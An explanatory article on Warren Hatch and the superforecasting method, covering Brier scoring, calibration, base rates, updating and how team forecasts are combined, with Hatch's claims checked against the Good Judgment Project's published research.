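# Warren Hatch on superforecasting: the method and its accuracy

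## Who Warren Hatch is and how forecasts are scored

Superforecasting is a way of predicting political, economic and other events. The forecaster puts a numerical probability on each event, revises the number as news comes in, and gets a score once the outcome is known. The method grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Pennsylvania. The team won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It called the volunteers with the best records, originally the top 2% or so, "superforecasters". Warren Hatch was one of the project's volunteers and now runs Good Judgment Inc., the company that came out of the project.

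According to Economics Explored's *How to be a Superforecaster w/ Warren Hatch, CEO of Good Judgment*, Hatch was a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, co-managed a hedge fund with seed money from Tiger Management, and then became a partner at McAlinden Research, where he looked for investment themes for institutional clients. He also holds a doctorate in politics from Oxford. In advertising an interview about his volunteer years, Good Judgment admits that "he wasn't an instant success". He was the company's president until he became its chief executive on 1 October 2019, according to a press release reposted on the blog Eponymous Pickle (2019).

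Hatch explains the method in podcasts, talks, webinars, press interviews and the newsletter of his company, Good Judgment Inc. One of the longest explanations is an episode of the podcast Manifold, which its co-host Hsu (2020) posted as *Warren Hatch on Seeing the Future in the Era of COVID-19*. Hatch also has a commercial interest in the method. Clients pay the company to put their own questions to its superforecasters or subscribe to a standing set of forecasts, and the company trains organizations that want to forecast for themselves. In 2020 about 150 superforecasters worked for it as independent contractors. This commercial interest is a reason to look for each of Hatch's numbers in published research, though it doesn't make him wrong.

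### The tournament

Hatch connects the tournament with the self-examination in US intelligence after the September 11 attacks and the errors over weapons of mass destruction. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research arm, wanted to know whether anyone could improve on the wisdom of the crowd, meaning the combined guess of many people. It funded five university-based groups and let them choose their methods. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) recounts that each group built its own platform but all worked on the same questions. Hatch says each group's one fixed duty was to submit a probability for every open question at the end of every day.

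One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012. Over the first two years, 199 questions closed. They stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 to 418.

The Good Judgment Project used the tournament to run its own experiment. Hatch describes three conditions. Some volunteers worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecast. Others traded in a prediction market, where they bought and sold contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar on a Republican victory costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is better than 60% will buy it, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. The rest worked in teams whose members shared information and competed against other teams.

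*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a fourth condition in the first year, in which people worked alone but saw how others' forecasts were spread. The researchers also split every condition three ways by training: none, training in building scenarios, or training in probability. They randomly assigned the 2,246 people who started to the resulting twelve groups. Team members beat people working alone, and because assignment was random, the researchers could credit the teamwork rather than differences between the people in each group.

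After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental groups and put these 60 superforecasters into five elite teams of twelve. Because it selected them for skill and also changed their surroundings, any later gap between them and other forecasters combines the effects of both.

In *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book that made the project famous, Tetlock and Gardner argue that foresight comes from habits of thinking, gathering information and updating beliefs, which any intelligent and determined person can learn, rather than from an inborn gift (passage reproduced in Principus, 2022). They also complain that people make forecasts to entertain, to comfort or to push an agenda, and that these mixed aims get in the way of measuring accuracy.

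### The Brier score

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which G. W. Brier proposed in 1950 in a weather journal. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70% therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

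Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a 90% forecast that fails scores 0.81, and lower scores are better. It also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she said 50%.

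The book and most of the project's papers use an older version of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, it counts both the "yes" and the "no", so scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. This version also works for questions with three or more possible answers.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Happens, doubled version | Does not happen, doubled version |
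|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two versions of the score are easy to mix up, even for the people who ran the project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power. It gives the doubled formula but prints the single-outcome scores, 0.16 and 0.36, instead of 0.32 and 0.72. In the transcript of Hatch's Manifold interview, a host makes a simpler mistake, squaring 0.3 and getting 0.9 instead of 0.09.

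The tournament averaged each forecaster's score over days as well as questions, which rewarded being early. If a question stays open for 100 days and ends in a yes, a forecaster who stays at 50% for 90 days and then moves to 90% averages 0.226, where lower is better. One who makes the same move after 10 days averages 0.034, less than a sixth of the first forecaster's error.

### What one miss can show

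Hatch's favorite example of how people misread probabilities is the 2016 US presidential election. He says the superforecasters and Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight both gave the Democrat roughly a 70% chance of winning and the Republican 30%. The Republican won, and many people concluded that the forecasts had been wrong.

A 70% forecast allows for a miss three times in ten. The superforecasters scored 0.49 on this one, which is poor but hardly evidence that their method is broken. The Republican victory counts far more heavily against a pundit who gave the Democrat 99%, because that forecast made it a 1-in-100 event, thirty times less likely than under the 70% forecast.

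It takes many 70% forecasts to test whether a forecaster's 70% is accurate. If ten unrelated events each have a 70% chance, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, so a record of five out of ten proves little. With a hundred such events, fifty or fewer will happen less than 0.01% of the time. Hatch's defense of a failed forecast, that 30% events do happen, also depends on a long record. Any forecaster can say this, but it is only convincing from one whose other 70% forecasts came true about 70% of the time.

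### Calibration and resolution

That match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Good forecasting requires it, but a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on 50 of 100 days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, of which 45 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 turn out wet. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his 90 good calls score 0.01 each and his 10 bad ones score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.09.

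What he has and she lacks is resolution, the ability to separate the events that happen from those that do not. Mellers and colleagues give the formula that ties the two together:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event followed. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the event followed each stated probability and how often it happened overall. Variability depends only on the events. It is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The second scores 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. The resolution is 0.4² = 0.16 because wet days made up 90% of one group and 10% of the other, each 0.4 away from the overall frequency of 0.5.

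The formula also penalizes forecasters for being too confident or too cautious. If the second forecaster had sorted the days just as well but said 100% and 0%, his calibration error would have been 0.01 and his score 0.10. If he had said 70% and 30%, the error would have been larger, at 0.04, and the score worse, at 0.13.

Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions can be misleading because the sets may differ in variability. In a desert town where it rains on 10 days out of 100, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every morning scores 0.09, the same as the skilled forecaster above, without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. A Brier score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other people who answered the same questions.

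### Hatch's figures on resolution

Hatch describes resolution as being "justifiably decisive". On Manifold, he said that about half of ordinary forecasters' probabilities lie between 35% and 65%, while the middle half of superforecasters' probabilities runs from 15% to 85%. He said that superforecasters remain calibrated even outside that range.

A calibrated forecaster who says 65% averages a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. That is barely better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. The average drops to 0.13 for forecasts of 85% and keeps falling as forecasts approach 0% or 100%.

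Neither range appears in the 2014 paper or the company's later study, so Hatch is the only source for both. That study, Karvetski's *Superforecasters* (2021), compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public on 108 questions. On average, the superforecasters gave a probability of 74% to outcomes that happened and 12% to outcomes that did not. The public gave 68% and 16%. These averages differ in the direction Hatch describes, but the size of his first range is harder to reconcile with them. With an average of 16%, fewer than half of the public's forecasts for outcomes that did not happen can have been 35% or higher. Karvetski counts each option of a multiple-choice question separately, which adds many low probabilities, so Hatch may have meant only yes-or-no questions.

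His claim that superforecasters keep their calibration has better support. Karvetski found an average gap of 1.4 percentage points between their forecasts and the actual frequencies, compared with 6.8 points for the public. Mellers and colleagues, using data from the tournament, also found that superforecasters were better calibrated than the trained teams. They attributed much of the superforecasters' accuracy to resolution. But every group in that earlier data, including superforecasters, was at least slightly overconfident.

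Hatch says that on some questions superforecasters reach an accurate forecast, such as 90%, 300 days before the rest of the crowd. Several published comparisons come close to this claim, but each gives a different lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes the book as saying that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, a lead of 200 days. He also quotes a seminar in which Tetlock compared superforecasters at 400 days with regular people at about 80, a lead of some 320 days, though Kokotajlo found the accompanying graph hard to interpret. In Karvetski's data, which came out after the Manifold interview, superforecasters 300 days out had smaller errors than the public had 30 days out. The lead fell to about 30 days near the end, when the public's error just before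 a question settled was about the same as the superforecasters' error 30 days earlier.

The number 300 comes from the book, where it is how many days ahead the superforecasters were forecasting. Hatch uses it for how many days ahead of everyone else they were. The book's comparisons are also averages over many questions, so they don't show when each group first reached 90% on a particular one. Hatch's qualifier "some" matters because the average question in the tournament's first two years was open for only 102 days, and a 300-day lead was impossible on most of them.

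## Making a forecast: the question, the base rate, updating and review

Hatch teaches the method as a checklist. *5 Steps for Finance Professionals to Become Superforecasters* (Lapidus, 2021) lists five steps from one of his webinars: start from a base rate (how often events of this kind have happened in comparable cases), write the forecast down with its reasons, compare it with other people's, update it, and keep score. Elsewhere he adds some groundwork: use numbers, word the question so that it can be settled, and break up questions that are too big. Most of this is already in Tetlock and Gardner's book. Hatch adds examples, his company's practice in writing questions, and some figures for how much updating helps, though the figures are the weakest part.

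### Numbers instead of words

In *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting*, an episode of Lynn Thoman's podcast, Hatch says President Kennedy asked his advisers whether a plan to invade Cuba would succeed. They said it had a "fair chance", which Kennedy took to mean more than 50%, while the analysts had something like 25% in mind. The story comes from the book. In the passage that Kokotajlo quotes, the assessment came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the man who wrote the words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, or 25%. Kennedy took the phrase as much more positive, but the passage gives no figure for him.

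Hatch also objects to forecasts made in words because someone who calls an event "a distinct possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. He adds that forecasters can average 25% and 55% to get 40%, but they can't average "maybe" and "a fair chance".

Kokotajlo cites research in which rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten points made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information. This is his response to the usual objection that the numbers are guesses too and only look precise. He concedes that the objection may be true of people with little practice.

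### A question that can be settled

Hatch told Thoman that getting the question right is "half the work". Everyone should understand the question the same way, the answer should be useful to somebody, and when the date arrives everyone should agree on whether the event happened.

In the tournament's first year or so, the government asked whether construction would begin on a Hong Kong businessman's planned canal through Nicaragua. Construction could mean building roads through the jungle or just a dignitary breaking ground with a golden shovel. Hatch thought the ceremony would count. The ceremony took place, but nothing else followed. A forecaster who expected exactly that would have said 95% if she thought a ceremony counted and 5% if she thought it didn't. If she picked the wrong reading, her Brier score would be 0.90 instead of 0.0025, even though she had correctly predicted what would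 happen in Nicaragua.

Hatch's company, Good Judgment, now attaches something like a small contract to each question, setting out how the question will be settled in different circumstances. A trained attorney runs the question team, and Hatch said the team's failure rate in 2024 was about zero. In August 2025, the company used a disagreement on CNBC about Tesla shares to show that even the word "month" needs defining.

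The book warns of a related mistake, answering an easier question than the one asked. In its example, the question is whether any test of Yasser Arafat's body for polonium will come back positive, but people are tempted to answer whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate him instead.

Mergers are one of Hatch's examples of profitable forecasts, because an edge of a few percentage points over the market price is worth a lot over time. Suppose two companies announce a merger (the deal and all its figures are illustrative). "Will the companies complete the merger by 31 December, according to a filing by either of them?" is a better question than "Will it go through?", which is too loose. The question also needs a rule for what happens if the companies change the terms before completion.

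### Breaking up large questions

Hatch uses the choice of where to go to school as an everyday example of a question that is too big. He splits it into whether the school supports its students, whether the curriculum is right, and what careers might follow. Management consultants are good at describing the different worlds a client might face, he said on Manifold, but they don't necessarily say which one is coming. His company likewise breaks these scenarios into "testable propositions" and gets a probability for each. A military client worried about a confrontation with China could also ask whether sending a carrier group to the South China Sea would make the outcome it wants more likely. Hatch would leave the decision itself to the client, since a 2% chance of a new outbreak means something different to a forecaster than to whoever has to prepare for it.

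He also breaks up questions about the distant future. In an interview with the asset manager Aviva Investors, he said that forecasting can work well up to one or two years ahead and gets hazier after that. For subjects such as the energy transition, his company tries a cluster of smaller questions, or picks one question as a rough indicator of the trend. Tetlock had proposed this in the book as "Bayesian question clustering". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar procedure, which breaks a strategic issue into the factors behind it and then into questions that forecasters can answer. The difficulty is that a good score on next year's battery prices doesn't show whether those prices were a good guide to the energy system of 2040.

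The book's model for breaking up problems is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked puzzles such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago. According to Farnam Street's summary of the book, Fermi split such a problem into parts he knew and parts he didn't. With invented round numbers, a million households with one piano for every twenty would have 50,000 pianos. If each piano needs one tuning a year and a tuner can do 1,000 a year, the city has work for 50 tuners. The parts of most clusters, including Hatch's school decision, don't multiply into a single answer as Fermi's do.

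Good Judgment's newsletter series *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* tells readers to estimate each part independently and then recombine them. This can go wrong with probabilities, because each one after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose the merger needs approval from three regulators and the forecaster gives each a 90% chance of approving it. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. But the regulators are looking at the same deal, and one approval makes the next more likely. If the second and third each approve 98% of the deals that the earlier regulators have approved, the answer is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 86%.

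The evidence that splitting a question into parts improves forecasts is thin. The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* cites critics who think that multiplying the probabilities of several steps reliably makes events look too unlikely. It also quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. The successes they list involved extending time series, which is a different task from multiplying probabilities. Splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired. One commenter says that people who split a question think about it for longer, which could explain some of any gain.

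### The base rate

Hatch recommends starting with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, which judges a case by the class it belongs to, and then turning to the inside view, which considers the particulars of the case. The book recommends the same order. Most people asked who will win the next presidential election start with the candidates, which is the inside view.

People tend to stay close to the first number they meet, which is called anchoring. Since forecasters will anchor on something, Hatch wants them to anchor on history. Lapidus describes an exercise of Kahneman's in which one group considers whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 10,000 feet, and another group considers the same question with 100 feet. The first group then guesses a height in the thousands of feet, and the second guesses one in the hundreds.

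To find a base rate, a forecaster must choose which class of past cases to use. Hatch imagines a guest at a royal wedding who wonders whether the marriage will last. She could look up the divorce rate among royal couples or, since the newlyweds are also celebrities, among celebrity couples. The narrower class may resemble the couple more closely, but it has fewer cases. With only ten royal marriages, one more divorce moves the base rate by ten percentage points. Hatch calls the choice of class the art in the method, and he has no rule for making it. Forecasters outside his company also find this difficult. Joseph Matveyenko, in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, calls the base rate "often the hardest step" and passes on a mentor's advice to use the base rate alone as the first forecast.

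A base rate also has to match the period the forecast covers. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, notes that ordinary forecasters give roughly the same probability whether an event has six months or twelve to happen, while better ones adjust. If governments of a certain kind fall at a steady rate, and 20% fall within a year, about 11% fall within six months.

For the merger, suppose that 90% of comparable deals closed by their target date. The forecaster starts at 90%.

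Looking for comparison classes has better support than decomposition. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues asked trained forecasters in the tournament's last year to tick which of ten taught principles they had used for each forecast. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores. However, the forecasters chose what to tick, so those who look for comparison classes may be better forecasters in other ways.

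### Written reasons

Hatch asks forecasters to write down why they chose their number. This clarifies their thinking, gives other people something to respond to, and lets the forecasters check later whether they were "right for the right reasons". He says good forecasters' explanations contain words like "however", while bad forecasters write "moreover" and pile up support for a single story, as he thinks Wall Street strategists do. The book likewise tells forecasters to look for forces that pull in opposite directions.

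In the merger case, the forecaster might write that 90% of comparable deals closed on time and that the companies barely compete with each other, but that the regulator has recently become stricter. She might add that an inquiry would lower her forecast below 80%. Writing that down in advance will make it harder for her to explain an inquiry away if one opens.

Hatch's comments about expert intuition, in a conversation on Manifold, are hard to reconcile with this advice. He said that forecasting becomes second nature to people who do a lot of it, and that they often can't say where a number came from. If so, they may have made up some of their written reasons afterwards.

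### Updating the merger forecast

Now the regulator opens an inquiry. Suppose regulators open inquiries into 60% of the deals that will fail and 20% of those that will close. Of 100 comparable deals, 90 will close, and 18 of those will face an inquiry. Ten will fail, and 6 of those will face one. So 18 of the 24 deals under inquiry will close, or 75%. The calculation is shorter using Bayes' rule with odds. The base rate of 90% is odds of 9 to 1 in favor of closing. An inquiry is three times as likely if the deal will fail, so we divide the odds by three to get 3 to 1, or 75%.

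| Forecast | Brier score if the deal closes in time | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (base rate) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 75% (after the inquiry) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

If 75% is the right probability, a forecaster who stays at 90% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who moves to 75% can expect 0.19. The 75% depends on the judgment that an inquiry is three times as likely for a deal that fails as for one that closes. If it were only twice as likely, the forecast would fall to 82%, and if it were five times as likely, to 64%. The forecaster also has to avoid counting the inquiry twice. If nearly all the deals behind her base rate faced inquiries, the 90% already allows for one.

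Sometimes a forecast should change even when there is no news. If 50 of the 90 successful deals close before October, a deal still pending on 1 October is one of 50, of which 40 will close by the deadline. Its chance has dropped to 80% only because time has passed.

### How much updating helps

Hatch's most striking figures are about updating. Lapidus quotes him on an experiment with a client's "charter holders", presumably chartered financial analysts, in which one update raised accuracy by 148%, two by 342%, and three by even more. Lapidus's article doesn't define the measure. It can't be the reduction in the Brier score, because no score can fall by more than 100%. If Hatch meant one divided by the Brier score, a forecaster who started at 0.25, for example, would improve to 0.10 with one update and 0.06 with two, far more than any effect in the published research on training or updating.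 We can't draw any conclusions from these figures without knowing how accuracy was measured and whether the people who updated were better forecasters to begin with.

He also says that 80% of the accuracy can come from the 20% of the work done after the first estimate, when a forecaster reads other people's comments and rethinks her own assumptions. He offers this as a rule of thumb, without data.

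The book says that commitment to updating and self-improvement, or "perpetual beta", was the strongest predictor of who became a superforecaster, a line that another issue of Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* quotes. It also recommends many small updates and an occasional large one. The most detailed test is by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, who studied 515 tournament forecasters working alone on 481 questions. They split them at the median by how often they forecast on each question (1.6 times) and by how far they moved each time (19 percentage points). They then scored each group on questions that they had not used for the sorting. Their scores, halved here to fit the 0-to-1 scale, were:

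| Updating pattern | Forecasters | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.146 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.187 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.197 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.216 |

Superforecasters, by then working in teams, averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

The frequency and size of forecasters' updates seem to matter for different reasons. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved more as the question went on. They also logged in more and clicked on more news. People who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. This is hard to square with Hatch's 80/20 rule, because a good part of the best forecasters' advantage was already present in their first forecasts.

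Telling people to make smaller updates would probably make their forecasts worse. Atanasov and colleagues reran everyone's forecasts with each change shrunk or enlarged by up to 30%. Shrinking the changes made the final scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved the scores, but only by 0.3%. If anything, forecasters changed their numbers slightly too little. Those who often re-entered the same number did a little worse than others.

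These forecasters chose how often to update, and most of their questions concerned politics, where news tends to arrive gradually. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that the pattern holds in fields such as drug trials, where a single announcement can settle the question. A merger under regulatory review may be more like a drug trial, and the 15-point move in the example is not a sign of poor forecasting.

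### The training experiment

The best causal evidence for the checklist comes from the project's training, because the researchers assigned it at random. Chang and colleagues found that a lesson of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. The lesson covered comparison classes, averaging different estimates, statistical models, updating and common biases. Mellers and colleagues found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years.

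Training also changed how people updated their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters made updates 12% smaller than untrained ones did, although nobody had told them to, and they estimate that this accounts for 29% of the gain in accuracy. Trained forecasters also updated about 15% more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment tested the lesson as a whole, so it can't show which steps on Hatch's list improve forecasts. Guessing is risky, because in the first year volunteers trained in building scenarios, much as intelligence analysts already were, improved their scores by 11%, while those taught about base rates and probability improved theirs by 10%.

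### Scoring, review and the alpha-Brier grid

Once a question is resolved, Hatch wants forecasters to score their forecast and reread their reasons. The book recommends the same kind of post-mortem and warns that hindsight makes whatever happened seem to have been obvious. Hatch says that feedback is how people improve. The tournament's results only partly support this. Volunteers could see their scores and rankings, but Chang and colleagues found that a previous year's experience didn't by itself make them significantly more accurate. Forecasters who returned to the same question more often, however, scored better.

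A forecaster can improve her score for the wrong reason. Suppose the merger fails because a bank withdraws its loan, and the regulator had no objection. The forecaster who went down to 75% scores 0.56, better than the 0.81 she would have got at 90%. But she lowered her forecast because of the inquiry, which had nothing to do with the failure. She would have to reread her notes to see that her reason was wrong.

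Hatch overlooks this when he applies scoring to investors. On Manifold he described a grid that he credits to Tetlock. The vertical axis shows alpha, an investor's return after allowing for the risk taken, and the horizontal axis shows the Brier score. Investors at the top have high returns, with accurate forecasters on the left and poor ones on the right. Hatch calls those in the upper right "better lucky than smart". His example is investors who bought shares in 2016 because they expected the Democrat to win and shares to rise as a result. They made money because shares rose even though the Republican won.

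The Brier score is computed from outcomes, as alpha is, although Hatch calls alpha a measure of outcomes and the Brier score a measure of process that shows whether someone was right for the right reasons. Someone who reaches 75% by studying the regulator gets the same score as someone who picks 75% at random. The grid can reveal a mistake in the middle of an argument if the investor has put a probability on that part. The 2016 investors, for example, would have had a poor score on the election question despite their profits. A reviewer can judge the reasoning itself only from the written reasons.

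Steve Hsu, the podcast's co-host, objected that an investor with high returns and poor Brier scores may well be lucky, but the scored events may also not be the ones that drive the market. A trader could be wrong about every election and still have a feel for prices. Hsu had already pointed out that people in finance disagree about whether even five or ten years of trades can separate alpha from luck, so the vertical axis, returns, is uncertain too. One way to test his trader would be to score forecasts of the prices themselves, such as whether a share will close above a given level on a given day. Given enough forecasts, a trader with a real feel for prices should score well.

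## Combining many forecasts into one

Hatch would put the merger forecaster on a team and combine the team's opinions into one number with the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation pioneered. In Lapidus's account, everyone first forecasts independently and anonymously, the organizer circulates the answers, and everyone then submits a second anonymous forecast. Hatch adds in his interview with Aviva Investors that nobody has to agree with the rest of the team, and that the team's forecast is the median, the middle number when the forecasts are sorted.

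Hatch uses anonymity to counter anchoring. In an ordinary meeting, he says, people drift toward the most senior person's view, but members of a forecasting platform don't know who their teammates are and have only the information to go on. In the second round, they can use that information to revise their forecasts. He told Manifold that media surveys of experts often lack this step, because each expert gives a number once and the organizers just take the median. During the COVID-19 pandemic, his company opened a closed platform where experts could read one another's views and revise their own. It uses a similar process for the long-run market assumptions that investment firms use for planning, in which participants also vote on the comments before their final update.

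The tournament tested a looser arrangement. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that volunteers in the project's polls could revise their forecasts as often as they wished. Mellers and colleagues report that teams outperformed people working alone four years in a row. That wasn't guaranteed, because people who work alone tend to make unrelated mistakes, which cancel in an average, while people who talk can adopt each other's mistakes. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said groupthink was not much of a threat. The teams met only online and had no leader, so they had more trouble coordinating than resisting pressure to conform. Hatch's separate first round should preserve more independence than open discussion does, but these experiments don't show whether it improves the final forecast.

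### Different backgrounds

Hatch compares a forecasting question to a mosaic that a team fills in. Once one member adds a tile, the others can look for something else, and a member with a different background may bring a tile the others would never have thought of. When one of Manifold's hosts asked whether he meant mixing people with high and low IQs, Hatch said he meant different mental models, education and experience. He said a team is "one person cloned multiple times" if everyone on it went to the same schools and had the same jobs.

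One of his stories shows what a tile might look like. In the summer before the 2016 election, some superforecasters from the Washington area drove through the Midwest and upstate New York. They saw yard signs overwhelmingly for one party, which was unusual, and changed their forecasts. But the superforecasters as a group still gave the Democrat about a 70% chance of winning, so the observation either didn't reach most of them or didn't persuade them.

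Hatch says that if he knew only that one group was cognitively diverse and another was not, he would have no doubt about listening to the diverse one. The project's experiment varied training and teamwork, not the mix of backgrounds, so it doesn't test this claim. Its best forecasters were also alike in some respects. Tetlock said that software engineers were heavily overrepresented among them, and Mellers and colleagues found that they tended to have a secular worldview.

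### The median and the dissenter

Suppose five team members put the chance of the merger at 5%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 72%. The median is 65% and the mean is 54.4%. Without the first forecaster, the median would be 67.5% and the mean 66.8%, so she moves the mean by more than 12 points and the median by only 2.5. Hatch prefers the median for this reason. It leaves her free to say what she thinks, whereas if the team used the mean, her colleagues might resent her for dragging their number down.

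The drawback is that the median is the same whether she says 5% or 64%. Suppose she says 5% because she has heard that the bank is about to withdraw its loan. If the deal fails, the median's Brier score is 0.42 and the mean's is 0.30, where lower is better. If it closes, the median's score is 0.12 and the mean's is 0.21. The median is better only if the true chance of closing is above 59.7%, which is halfway between the mean and the median.

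Hatch replies that the dissenter's colleagues will read her reasons and update. If the news about the loan moves them to 20%, 25%, 40% and 60%, the group's median drops to 25%, which would score 0.06 if the deal fails. This requires that she can put her reason into words and that the others believe it. Hatch also says that a dissenter who turns out to be right will get more attention next time. That is too late for this merger, and on an anonymous platform it works only if each member keeps the same pseudonym.

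The podcast's hosts raised the opposite problem, a member who copies the median. Hatch said these free riders get bored and leave, and that his company hasn't found them to be a material problem. While they stay, they make the team look bigger without adding information, and they make the median even harder for a dissenter to move.

### Teams against prediction markets

Hatch told Aviva Investors that prediction markets tend to do better than teams when a question is a week or a month from settling, but that teams do better most of the time. He attributes the teams' advantage to incentives, because teammates gain from sharing what they know, while traders gain from keeping it to themselves or even spreading false information that helps their position.

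Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, compared prediction markets with prediction polls, in which forecasters state probabilities directly, on 261 events over two seasons of the tournament. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll. The market was a continuous double auction, where a trade takes place whenever a buyer's offer meets a seller's. People in the polls worked alone or in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The researchers ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score.

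In both seasons, the market's prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers combined the forecasts with an algorithm. The algorithm gave less weight to older forecasts and more weight to people with better records, then recalibrated the result to correct its usual over- or underconfidence. Discounting older forecasts matters because a simple mean can include forecasts that people haven't looked at for weeks. If half the team has moved to 75% after the regulator's inquiry and the other half still shows last month's 90%, the mean is 82.5%.

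Hatch's claim is therefore true of teams whose forecasts are combined with a good algorithm, but this experiment doesn't support it for a simple average. The polls' biggest advantage came at the beginning of long questions, which fits what he says about timing, although it doesn't mean that polls fall behind markets near the deadline. His point about incentives looks weaker, because the traders' prices beat the simple mean even though the traders competed on earnings and had good reason to keep information to themselves.

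The experiment also included ordinary forecasters, whom a related paper, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, calls "sub-elite". Tetlock said in 2015 that ordinary teams and markets performed about equally well, while superforecasters beat the project's market by roughly 25 to 30%.

Economists might object that a research market without serious money at stake is easy to beat. Tetlock raised this objection himself and conceded that the tournament hadn't shown that superforecasters could regularly beat deep, liquid markets, which have many traders and a lot of money. This is a problem for Hatch's merger example, because the shares of a large company that has agreed to a takeover trade in such a market. The tournament is no evidence that a team can beat their price by even the few percentage points he has in mind.

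### Extremizing

On Manifold, Hatch described an algorithm that "further squeezes out the noise" from a group's forecast. He said that this step alone could add 10 to 20 percentage points to accuracy during the research project, but he didn't say how he measured accuracy. Tetlock calls it the "extremizing algorithm" because it moves the combined forecast away from 50%.

If *p* is the combined probability and *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, the formula is:

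extremized forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. In odds, 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9. An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and one below 1 moves it toward 50%.

Extremizing a forecast from 70% to 84.5% improves its expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the events happen with frequency *q*, a forecast *f* has an expected score of (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast closer to *q* has the better expected score. Extremizing improves the expected score from 0.15 to 0.13 if the events happen 84.5% of the time, but worsens it from 0.21 to 0.23 if they happen 70% of the time.

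An average can be too cautious because each person knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the odds of the merger to 7 to 3. Each forecasts 70%, so their average is also 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84.5%, which is what the formula gives with a = 2. But if both forecasters got their evidence from the same article, they have only one piece between them, and 70% is right.

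A shared base rate causes the same problem. If everyone starts from the merger's 90% and learns nothing more, extremizing with a = 2 raises the forecast to 98.8% by counting the same historical record twice. Forecasters who follow Hatch's advice to start from a base rate have more information in common, so there is less for extremizing to correct.

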